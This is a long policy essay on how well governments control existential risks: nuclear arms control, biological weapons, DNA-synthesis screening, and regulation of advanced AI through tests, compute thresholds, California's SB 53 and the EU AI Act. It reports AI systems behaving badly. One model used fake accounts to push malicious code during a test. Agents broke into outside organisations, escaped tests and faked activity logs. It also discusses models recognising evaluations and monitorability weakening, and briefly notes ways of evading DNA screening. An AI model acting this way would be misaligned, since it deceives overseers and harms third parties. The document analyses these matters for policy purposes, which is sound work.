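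New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that in January 2025 the State Department judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, but the department was confident there had been no large breach.

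Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) takes this as a sign that the weakened treaty still influenced both governments. Another possibility is that neither wanted more warheads at the time. But Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, told senators that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States if both abandoned the limits. If she is right, the treaty was restraining a buildup that Russia was able to carry out.

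President Putin had offered to keep to New START's limits for another year. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States let the treaty lapse without a formal reply, and that Russia then promised to respect the limits for as long as the United States did. Washington wants a new agreement that also addresses China's growing arsenal, while China says that the United States and Russia, as the larger powers, should make cuts first. The United States and Russia can no longer check on each other as they could when the treaty was working fully. NTI, an American organisation working on nuclear and biological threats, warns that this encourages each side to plan for the worst.

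The presidents of all three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the same countries, with Britain and France, have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister said there were no grounds to expect arms control talks to resume, RIA Novosti reported.

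It is also unclear how much these cuts have reduced existential risk. A nuclear war would be most likely to threaten humanity as a whole by filling the upper atmosphere with soot, which would block sunlight and ruin harvests. One estimate, written to persuade donors to fund work on AI instead, multiplies three numbers:

- a 1.31 per cent chance each year that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war;
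- a 4.22 per cent chance that the war then leaves the world without enough food;
- a one in a million chance that the famine kills everyone.

The result is a risk of extinction of about one in two billion a year. It depends heavily on the last number, which is based on how long a typical mammal species lasts, about a million years, and not on evidence about famines. Luke Oman, a climate scientist who has modelled nuclear winter, guessed that a war releasing 150 million tonnes of soot would have between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction. His estimate is ten to a hundred times higher than that last number, though it is for a worse famine. Even if he is right, cutting arsenals has mostly protected people from an enormous catastrophe that humanity would survive. The cuts matter more for existential risk if a collapse could leave survivors unable to rebuild.

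### How many countries have the bomb

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Today there are nine. Kennedy was talking about a ban on nuclear tests, and warning what might happen "unless we are successful", as RealClearWorld's *Nuclear Proliferation Is Slow but Frightening* (2021) quotes him. An agreement of that kind followed within months, so the slower spread could mean that policy worked or that the forecast was too gloomy, though people often cite it as a triumph for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons.

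Forecasters have a poor record of predicting nuclear proliferation. Yusuf (2016), in *Nuclear Futures*, calls it a paradox that proliferation is among the most closely studied security questions and also among the worst predicted. Early forecasters thought rich industrial countries would inevitably get the bomb. Brookings' *Predicting Proliferation* reports that they worried mainly about developing countries after China's first test in 1964, and considered the industrial world stable by the 1980s. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, criticises both optimists and pessimists for assuming that the number of nuclear powers naturally rises over time. If there is no such trend, a steady number is weaker evidence that policy has held it down.

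The political scientist Kenneth Waltz was known for arguing that more nuclear powers might make the world safer. In *Waltz Responds*, he argues that nuclear weapons spread slowly because most countries feel safe enough without them, not because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But policy is part of why some of those countries feel safe, since the United States has promised to defend Germany, Japan and South Korea.

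The histories of individual countries are better evidence than the forecasts. Brookings' *Will Putin's invasion spur nuclear proliferation?* lists many countries that gave up nuclear weapons or programmes. South Africa dismantled a small arsenal. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory, and military or diplomatic pressure made Iraq, Libya and Syria stop their programmes. Diplomacy and force clearly helped in several of these cases, but they did not stop North Korea, which SIPRI estimates has about 60 warheads.

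Even this partial success is a limited guide to AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restrained countries that didn't have nuclear weapons, and the countries that did wanted to keep others from getting them. An agreement to halt dangerous AI would have to restrain the countries and companies in the lead. A closer comparison is the nuclear powers' promise in the same treaty to work towards disarmament, which they have not kept. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row.

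### Diseases and biological weapons

Health policy's one complete success is the eradication of smallpox, which killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its vaccination campaign in 1967, the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the campaign during the Cold War. The Soviet Union had proposed it and donated much of the vaccine, and an American ran it.

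Hardly anyone disputes that the vaccination campaign eradicated smallpox, but smallpox was an unusually easy target. The virus infected only humans, its rash made patients easy to identify, and a single vaccination protected people for years. Smallpox had existed for centuries without threatening the survival of the species. An engineered version might threaten it, and people are more vulnerable now because countries stopped vaccinating after the campaign succeeded. In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute quoted a scenario by the judge Richard Posner in which terrorists release an untreatable strain of smallpox in major airports, and the first few thousand victims each infect five or six other people before anyone feels ill.

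The main protection against deliberate biological attacks is the Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972. It bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the truth only in 1992. Negotiators spent years on a plan for inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, saying the plan wouldn't catch cheats and would expose commercial and military secrets.

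The treaty may still do some good. No government openly keeps biological weapons, whereas most nuclear powers advertise their arsenals. But the United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because it saw little military use for them. The treaty failed to stop a powerful country that did want the weapons, which was its clearest test.

After COVID-19, governments tried again to prepare for pandemics. In May 2025, WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. It is meant to improve surveillance and get vaccines to poorer countries faster. The United States, which was leaving the WHO, took no part. Members postponed the hardest question, how countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. Countries couldn't sign the agreement until members had settled that question,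 and 60 would then have to ratify it before it took effect. It is too early to credit the agreement with reducing any risk.

### What makes a risk easier to control

These cases differ in ways that help to explain the results, and the table compares them with AI.

| | Asteroids | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Not relevant | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Hardly any | Advanced chips, though better software reduces the number needed |
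| Clear danger line | An orbit that meets the Earth's | Weapons-grade material or a test explosion | Clear for known pathogens but not for new ones | None that experts agree on |
| Profit from crossing it | None | Military power, at great expense | Very little | Potentially enormous |
| Time to learn from failures | Usually decades of warning | Eighty years of accidents and crises | Some, from natural outbreaks and laboratory leaks | Plenty with weak systems, perhaps none with superintelligence |
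| Ease of copying | Not relevant | Each bomb needs its own material | Pathogens reproduce | Anyone with enough chips can run a stolen copy |
| Who has to hold back | Nobody | Mostly countries without the bomb | Governments and small groups | The leading companies and countries |

In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute said AI and synthetic biology would be harder to control than nuclear weapons, because neither needed anything as rare as uranium-235 or plutonium-239. That now looks partly wrong for AI, because frontier models depend on specialised chips that very few companies can make. By one count, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, Nvidia has about 90 per cent of the market for data-centre processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. AI chips are therefore probably easier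 to control than the supplies a terrorist would need to make a virus.

Yudkowsky accepts that a narrow supply chain might make chips controllable. He also thinks scarcity helped control nuclear weapons, since not every country can mine uranium and the centrifuges that enrich it are still hard to build. But he sees three ways in which AI differs. More powerful AI brings more wealth, and nobody knows where the danger begins, two points he illustrates with imaginary bombs that produce gold. AI also depends on software, and better software could get many times more out of the same chips.

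Governments can count and control scarce chips, but this gives them at most partial control over AI, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same number. Inspectors also can't tell from a chip what its owner is using it for. Fuel for most nuclear reactors contains less than 5 per cent uranium-235, while a weapon typically needs about 90 per cent, and an inspector can measure the difference. But a data centre performs much the same arithmetic whether it is training a harmless model or a dangerous one.

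Registering every chip would not solve the problem that profits rise as AI advances while nobody knows at what point it becomes dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that each new generation of AI doubles a company's revenue and has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A company might accept that risk each time, but after ten generations the chance that a catastrophe has happened is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. By contrast, a country that doubled its nuclear arsenal spent more and didn't become any richer.

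Past bans show how much profit matters. In the discussion of Soares's essay on warning shots, one commenter noted that poison gas had failed to break the stalemate in the trenches of the First World War. The major powers lost little by giving it up and could then press smaller countries to do the same. Another commenter noted that inspectors had verified the destruction of most of the world's chemical weapons, so a ban with inspections can work when few governments want the weapon. Industry could replace the gases that damage the ozone layer with others that worked as well. No safe product offers everything that companies and armies hope to get from more powerful AI.

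AI is also harder to contain than nuclear weapons because it can be copied. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of an online conversation from September 2021, Yudkowsky imagines the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services each stealing a powerful system that is safe only while nobody gives it more computing power. China and Russia decide not to run it, but France passes it to three companies, and everyone dies. A thief can't copy a stolen bomb or make it more powerful by plugging in more machines. Controlling chips would help, because a thief without enough of them couldn't run the system at a dangerous level.

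How well governments can learn from AI failures depends on whether superintelligent systems fail in similar ways to weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union learned from the Cuban missile crisis and set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. Developers can learn from today's AI accidents in the same way, but Yudkowsky expects that those lessons won't carry over to superintelligence, because a system that is clever enough will hide its faults until nobody can correct it.

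### Defences that don't regulate AI

Governments can reduce one part of AI risk, the use of AI to help cause a pandemic, with the same tools they use against other pandemics. A person who wants to recreate a virus can order pieces of its DNA from a company and assemble them. AI might help by explaining the steps or fixing mistakes, but it can't supply the DNA. If the company checks its orders, it may stop the attack regardless of which AI model the attacker used or what safeguards that model had.

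Screening usually works like this:

1. A customer sends the company the genetic sequence to be made.
2. Software compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins.
3. If there is a match, an employee checks who the customer is and why they want it.
4. The company fills the order, or refuses it and may alert the authorities.

An attacker can try to get round screening by splitting a DNA order between several companies, choosing one that doesn't screen, or buying a benchtop machine that makes DNA. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI design tools could also rewrite the sequences of known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. They worked with DNA suppliers on a fix that caught most, but not all, of the designs likely to work as toxins.

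Many large suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders voluntarily, but governments have been slow to make screening compulsory. Under a 2024 American framework, organisations with federal research funding were to buy only from suppliers that screen. The May 2025 executive order that paused some pathogen research also gave officials 90 days to revise that framework, and they missed the deadline. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan called for enforceable screening requirements for federally funded institutions. At the start of 2026 the United States still had no law requiring every supplier to screen. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. Screening is cheap, the industry largely accepts it, and officials have a fairly clear list of what to look for. This suggests that governments can be slow to act even when a risk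 meets most of the sceptics' conditions.

Other defences work without catching the attacker. The protective equipment, vaccines and wastewater monitoring in Shulman and Thornley's package would help against a natural outbreak, a laboratory leak or a terrorist attack, even if the attacker had used an AI model that no regulator knew about.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of existential catastrophe from AI is 10 per cent, of which 2 percentage points come from terrorists who use AI to make a plague and 8 from misalignment. If screening and these other defences halve the risk from such a plague, they remove one percentage point, or a tenth of the total AI risk, without any rules about AI. Even perfect defences against terrorists would leave the 8 points from misalignment.

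Biosecurity measures would do much less about misalignment, because a misaligned superintelligence wouldn't need to use a pathogen, and if it did, it could design one that matched nothing on a DNA supplier's list. In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky argued that people can't reliably judge what DNA sequences designed by such a system will produce. He expected it to use proteins to build microscopic machines, which a company screening orders for smallpox wouldn't recognise. Masks and vaccines wouldn't help against an attack on power grids, or against a system that gained control without killing anyone at first.

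These defences might still stop a weaker misaligned system. One reader of the conversation pointed out that AI systems will depend on people for electricity and hardware until they can supply their own. A system at that stage might have to order DNA from an ordinary company under a false name, and good checks on customers could expose it. People could then learn from the failed attempt before they built anything stronger.

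### Whether policy works for other risks

Policy has a mixed record on other existential risks. It has worked for asteroids. Governments have also reduced the danger from nuclear weapons, but the end of the Cold War helped, and the arsenals available for use are growing again. The ban on biological weapons failed when a major power wanted to break it, and rules on synthetic DNA are still incomplete.

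Policy has worked best where it needed money and organisation but not the consent of the people creating the danger. Nobody creates the danger from asteroids, so searching for them with telescopes needs no such consent, and vaccines protect people whether or not an attacker obeys the law. This gives sceptics of AI policy a reasonable case for spending on pandemic defences, even though governments have done badly at controlling biological weapons. Nobody has a comparable defence against a misaligned superintelligence. Unless researchers find one, governments will have to persuade or force developers to hold back, and that kind of policy has a weaker record.

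## Can regulators tell safe AI from unsafe AI? Tests, thresholds and the first laws

Governments can make developers hold back only if officials can decide which models are too dangerous. The sceptic in the 2019 forum exchange thought nobody could give officials a clear standard for that. Governments have since adopted tests of how models behave and counts of the computing operations used to train them. California and the European Union have passed laws that rely on both.

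### What a test can show

An evaluation for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, usually goes like this:

1. Evaluators choose tasks that a model would have to manage in order to do serious harm.
2. They build an environment for the tasks, often a copy of a real network, and give the model the tools an attacker would have.
3. They run each task many times, because a model may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next.
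4. They compare the success rate with a level that the developer set in advance. A model above that level needs extra safeguards.

To find out what a model tends to do, evaluators give it opportunities to misbehave and record how often it takes them. They might set a task that it can finish only by cheating, or leave a password where it isn't supposed to look.

Some tests already give officials a usable number. The UK government reported that testers at its AI Security Institute (AISI) took minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, but several hours with the next generation of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. A law could set a minimum number of hours. The testers still found some way past every system's safeguards, so the number measures how much effort an attack takes.

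Tests like this are better suited to misuse than to misalignment. Testers can do whatever a real attacker would do, but in a misalignment test the possible adversary is the model itself, and testers can't act in its place.

Failing a test is also more informative than passing one. A model that breaks into the copied network clearly has the ability, but one that doesn't may lack it, may have been given poor instructions by the testers, or may have held back. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research were becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

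Tests can miss rare failures even if a model never holds back. If a model misbehaves in none of *n* independent trials, statisticians usually put the upper limit on its true rate of misbehaviour at about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. A thousand clean trials therefore show only that the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, so a model that carries out a million tasks a day could still misbehave in up to about 3,000 of them. To lower the limit to one in a million, testers would need about three million clean trials that all resemble real use.

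### When a model suspects a test

Tests don't resemble real use if the model can distinguish between the two, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when AISI tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

That figure doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in 96 per cent of cases, since a person can suspect a trick and still act normally. Anthropic came closer to measuring the effect by using tools that read a model's internal states and having a second AI model judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that this happened in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from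 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

The size of the effect matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real situations of some kind but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of trials, testers will see two cases of misbehaviour in a thousand trials (0.05 × 0.04) instead of 50. If suspicion changes its behaviour in only 43 per cent of trials, they will see 28 or 29. Testers could correct for the effect if they knew its size, but knowing how often a model is suspicious isn't enough.

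A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour look worse. During an AISI test of hacking skills in July 2026, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models, and they advise evaluators to count such behaviour as evidence of misalignment even if the model believed that nothing was real.

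Newer models behaved better in this kind of test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, which could be better training or a greater ability to detect tests. Both organisations have expert staff and close access to the models, so if they can't agree on what an improved score means, an official in another ministry can't be expected to know.

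The incident also led AISI to stop its riskiest hacking evaluations until it had tightened limits on the models' internet access, begun monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It was able to resume most of the work around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Officials could rely less on tests before release if somebody could reliably catch misbehaviour afterwards. The usual method is to have a second AI model read a model's actions and written reasoning and block anything harmful. AISI has been tracking the properties that make this possible, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of them are weakening, some faster than they expected.

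Developers know that passing tests proves little, so they argue for a model's safety on several grounds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that no one has noticed. It bases this on tests, experience with earlier models, and Anthropic's training methods. It also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Such an argument may well be sound, but an official has to weigh it claim by claim, which makes it far from a legible standard.

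With today's tests, a cautious inspector would find plenty of reasons to reject a model, and would easily have rejected Mythos 5. The tests are much less useful for certifying that a model is safe. As models improve, evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested) will make even rejection harder.

### Counting operations

A compute threshold avoids these difficulties because it ignores behaviour, though it also leaves open whether any model above it is dangerous. For the main stage of training, a common rule of thumb is

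operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with a trillion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

That hypothetical model falls just below the threshold in California's SB 53, which is 10²⁶ operations including any later training, but far above both EU thresholds. According to AI Security Wire, the EU sets lighter duties for general-purpose models above 10²³ operations and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk", above 10²⁵. The 10²⁵ threshold is only a presumption, and the European Commission can apply the stricter duties to a smaller model that it considers just as capable.

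Legislators meant California's law to cover the frontier, but its threshold of 10²⁶ operations misses some frontier models. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than this, including some that advanced the frontier. A reader pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that "most" leaves room for the very strongest models to have used more. Even if they did, the threshold would still have missed other models that advanced the frontier.

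Anthropic still has some duties under the law. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer and has to protect whistleblowers, for example. But it has to publish a report with each release and tell the state about incidents only for models above the threshold, so it could release a smaller, equally capable model without publishing a report.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, argued for a lower compute threshold the same day, the technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic called 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, but has recommended 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

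A lower threshold would help for a while. If algorithms improve at the rate Barnett cited, halving the computation needed every nine months, lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would offset about two and a half years of progress. Then someone would have to lower it again. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definition every year, starting by January 2027, but the department can only make recommendations to the legislature.

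Officials also can't easily check who is above a threshold. They can't tell from a finished model how many operations went into training it, and McCandlish said that developers usually keep the figure secret for competitive reasons. Kaplan discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist to base limits on AI on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. This measure leaves out what the model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, where developers teach it to write code and solve scientific problems.

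These figures weaken the argument that a blunt ban is the policy officials could most easily apply. A ban on training above 10²⁶ operations would have allowed most of the Claude models of 2026. Supporters of a ban can answer that governments should set the limit much lower, and they may be right, but the lower the limit, the more harmless models it would cover and the more developers would object.

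### What California's law requires

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The California Governor's Office (2025) presented it as a way to protect the public while encouraging innovation. The law concerns "catastrophic risk", which the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident has to involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. An existential catastrophe would be at least a hundred million times deadlier than the 50-person threshold, but some of the causes are the same.

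A developer with a frontier model and annual revenue above $500 million has to:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, including how far outside testers took part;
- send the state confidential summaries of the risk from using its models internally, normally every three months;
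- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

The law leaves each company to write its own standard for what counts as a safe model, and the state can fine a company that breaks its standard. This cleverly avoids the sceptic's objection, because an official who doesn't understand alignment can still check whether a company followed its standard, but it also lets a company with a weak standard comply fully.

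SB 53 replaced a tougher bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. SB 53 also became weaker as it moved through the legislature. The table draws on the San Francisco Public Press's comparison of the drafts and on an analysis by a California Assembly committee.

| Subject | Earlier draft of SB 53 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
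| Outside audits | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Maximum fine for a mass-casualty event | $10 million | $1 million |
| Theft of or tampering with a model | Report it if it could create a safety risk | Report it only if somebody dies or is hurt |
| Shutdown | Disclose whether the company can still shut a model down | No duty |
| Whistleblowers | Wider protection | Only employees who work on serious safety risks, and no contractors |

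One change made the law stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe, which an earlier draft had set at more than 100 casualties. No one in the state capitol has taken credit for the late edits, and the office of the law's author, Scott Wiener, said it could not explain them. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the narrower protection for staff in particular. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for even the smallest company in this class.

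### An incident outside the law

The first serious test of SB 53 came when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights (the parameters that a thief would need to run a copy), changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt;
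- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three didn't apply, since there were no reports of injuries or of damage on that scale. The fourth is less clear. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs. The law makes an exception for evaluations that set out to elicit deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking skills, so one could argue that the break-in qualified if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deciding whether it did takes the kind of judgement that the sceptic said officials couldn't make.

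McCandlish instead blamed the compute threshold. If the models involved had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the duty to report wouldn't have applied, whatever the models did. He also said that Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures, so his explanation may be a guess.

The public learned of the break-in because OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to disclose it. OpenAI also let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate, but on its own terms. They could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed odd behaviour weeks earlier. They also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards and response had been adequate, which a regulator would have wanted to know first.

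Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, says it would have allowed the state to start building a system of compulsory audits. They are probably right that the state would have known more. It is harder to say whether an auditor would have found the weakness in time, since OpenAI's own staff had seen warning signs and carried on.

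### Promises and lawsuits

In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires, and promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that a watchdog called the Midas Project found OpenAI had assigned no tiers to its next three releases, GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

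OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It assessed the models under an older internal policy and rated Astra "critical" for hacking, the policy's highest level. But the Midas Project says that policy has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the break-in had just highlighted. If the Midas Project is right, the law led OpenAI to make a written commitment about loss of control but not to publish the assessment. California's attorney general, who alone can enforce SB 53, could seek up to $1 million for each violation.

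The allegation shows one strength of the law. A small non-profit could compare two sets of public documents and point to a gap between them, which it couldn't have done if OpenAI had promised nothing. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

On 16 November the state sued OpenAI over the break-in. Its central allegation is that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). That allegation resembles an ordinary claim of carelessness more than a claim under SB 53. It doesn't depend on how many operations the models used or whether OpenAI had to report the incident.

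General law may therefore cover conduct that the special law misses, and a large award would give every developer a reason to be more careful. But a court acts after the damage, with evidence about how it happened, which works for accidents that people survive. Lawsuits also have the same weakness as the compulsory insurance in the 2014 brief, since the threat of being sued can't add much deterrence to the threat of extinction.

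A more favourable account of SB 53 came from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and can then write better laws. The same report says that California needs stronger evaluators and fuller information about serious incidents, and has to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. (Since working on it, one contributor has joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and a third, Dean Ball, OpenAI.)

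The "trust" half of this approach is much more developed than the "verify" half. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish if they describe what kind of material they removed and why. The state has no power under the law to inspect the redacted parts, according to the San Francisco Public Press. A voluntary assessment suggests how much companies could redact. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

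New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. The bill New York's legislature first passed was stricter than California's law. It would have made companies report incidents that showed an increased risk of serious harm even if nobody was hurt, let officials read most blacked-out passages, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act gives officials more power. Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Those duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026), officials can now demand technical records, examine how a model works, question staff and order changes.

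Regulators can fine a company just for refusing to answer or blocking an evaluation, a lawyer told The Next Web. The maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $10 billion could owe $300 million in Europe, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

The Commission doesn't have to rely on a developer's tests, but it needs people who can run better ones. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the EU was expanding its AI Office to enforce the rules. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people. Like AISI, they have to evaluate models that may detect a test, and legal access to a model doesn't help them interpret the results if it has done so.

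The Commission began enforcement by asking developers for information. By 31 July it was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In September Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed that it had sent some leading developers the first formal requests for information, covering cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission didn't name the companies, and Virkkunen said it had left some out because it was already in close contact with them.

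A harder case followed in October, when the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped during tests and hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers such escapes. The Act largely exempts research and testing that a company does before putting a model on the market.

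California's law, SB 53, has a similar gap. Both laws deal mainly with released models, although SB 53 also requires summaries of the risk from internal use. That focus makes sense for misuse, since a terrorist needs access to a model. But a misaligned system could become dangerous while its developer is still testing it, and the incidents of 2026 began that way. If the Commission decides that the Act doesn't apply, Europe will have strong powers over models after release but only weak ones during testing.

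Politics may limit enforcement too. In July the EU fined Google $1 billion under a different law, and President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs in return. A large fine for an American AI company would risk the same response.

### What developers did differently

The laws have coincided with real changes in what developers disclose. It is harder to show that the laws caused them.

| What developers did | Why the law may not be the cause | Evidence that would help |
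|---|---|---|
| Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 | SB 53 had not taken effect, and its own text says that the major developers already did this voluntarily | Whether later frameworks promise more or less |
| OpenAI published a framework that covers loss of control | The EU's code of practice lists the same four categories of risk, so Europe may deserve the credit | Records of why OpenAI chose them |
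| Anthropic gave the EU access to its Mythos model in June 2026 | The EU had asked for months, and its powers had not begun | Whether companies grant access sooner now that refusal is finable |
| OpenAI and Anthropic told EU officials about their models' break-ins | Both companies also announced them to the public | Reports of incidents that nobody outside had heard of |

The Mythos case is probably the best evidence of an effect, because Anthropic agreed after a long delay and only weeks before the Commission gained the power to insist. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had given this as its reason. The compute thresholds could provide another test. If developers disclose much more about models just above 10²⁶ operations than about equally capable models just below, the law is the likely explanation. Outsiders can't yet make this comparison, because they don't know which models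 are above the threshold.

Changes in disclosure make people safer only if they alter someone's decision. For example, a company might delay a profitable model because a framework requires it, or an official might read an incident report and order a repair. Christiano's case for moderate regulation depends on decisions like these, especially on developers stopping when their protections aren't ready. The public information about the first year of both laws concerns documents, access and inquiries.

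Even a delayed release would be only indirect evidence about existential risk. Researchers cannot observe the extinctions a law has prevented, so they would have to use substitutes, such as how often models misbehave in real use or how quickly developers fix known faults. Better figures would not persuade Yudkowsky, because he expects superintelligence to fail differently from today's systems.

California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on critical safety incidents, starting in January 2027. The report will combine the cases and leave out names. It may show how many incidents companies reported, but a total of zero could mean that the models behaved well, that the definition of an incident was too narrow or that companies didn't report what happened.

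## Can rivals hold each other to limits?

Two governments that both fear an AI catastrophe may still race towards one if each expects the other to keep racing. Whether they race depends on how dangerous they think it is and whether either could catch the other cheating.

### When it pays to race

Suppose two states must each choose between racing for superintelligence and halting. The figures are invented, and each state cares only about its own result.

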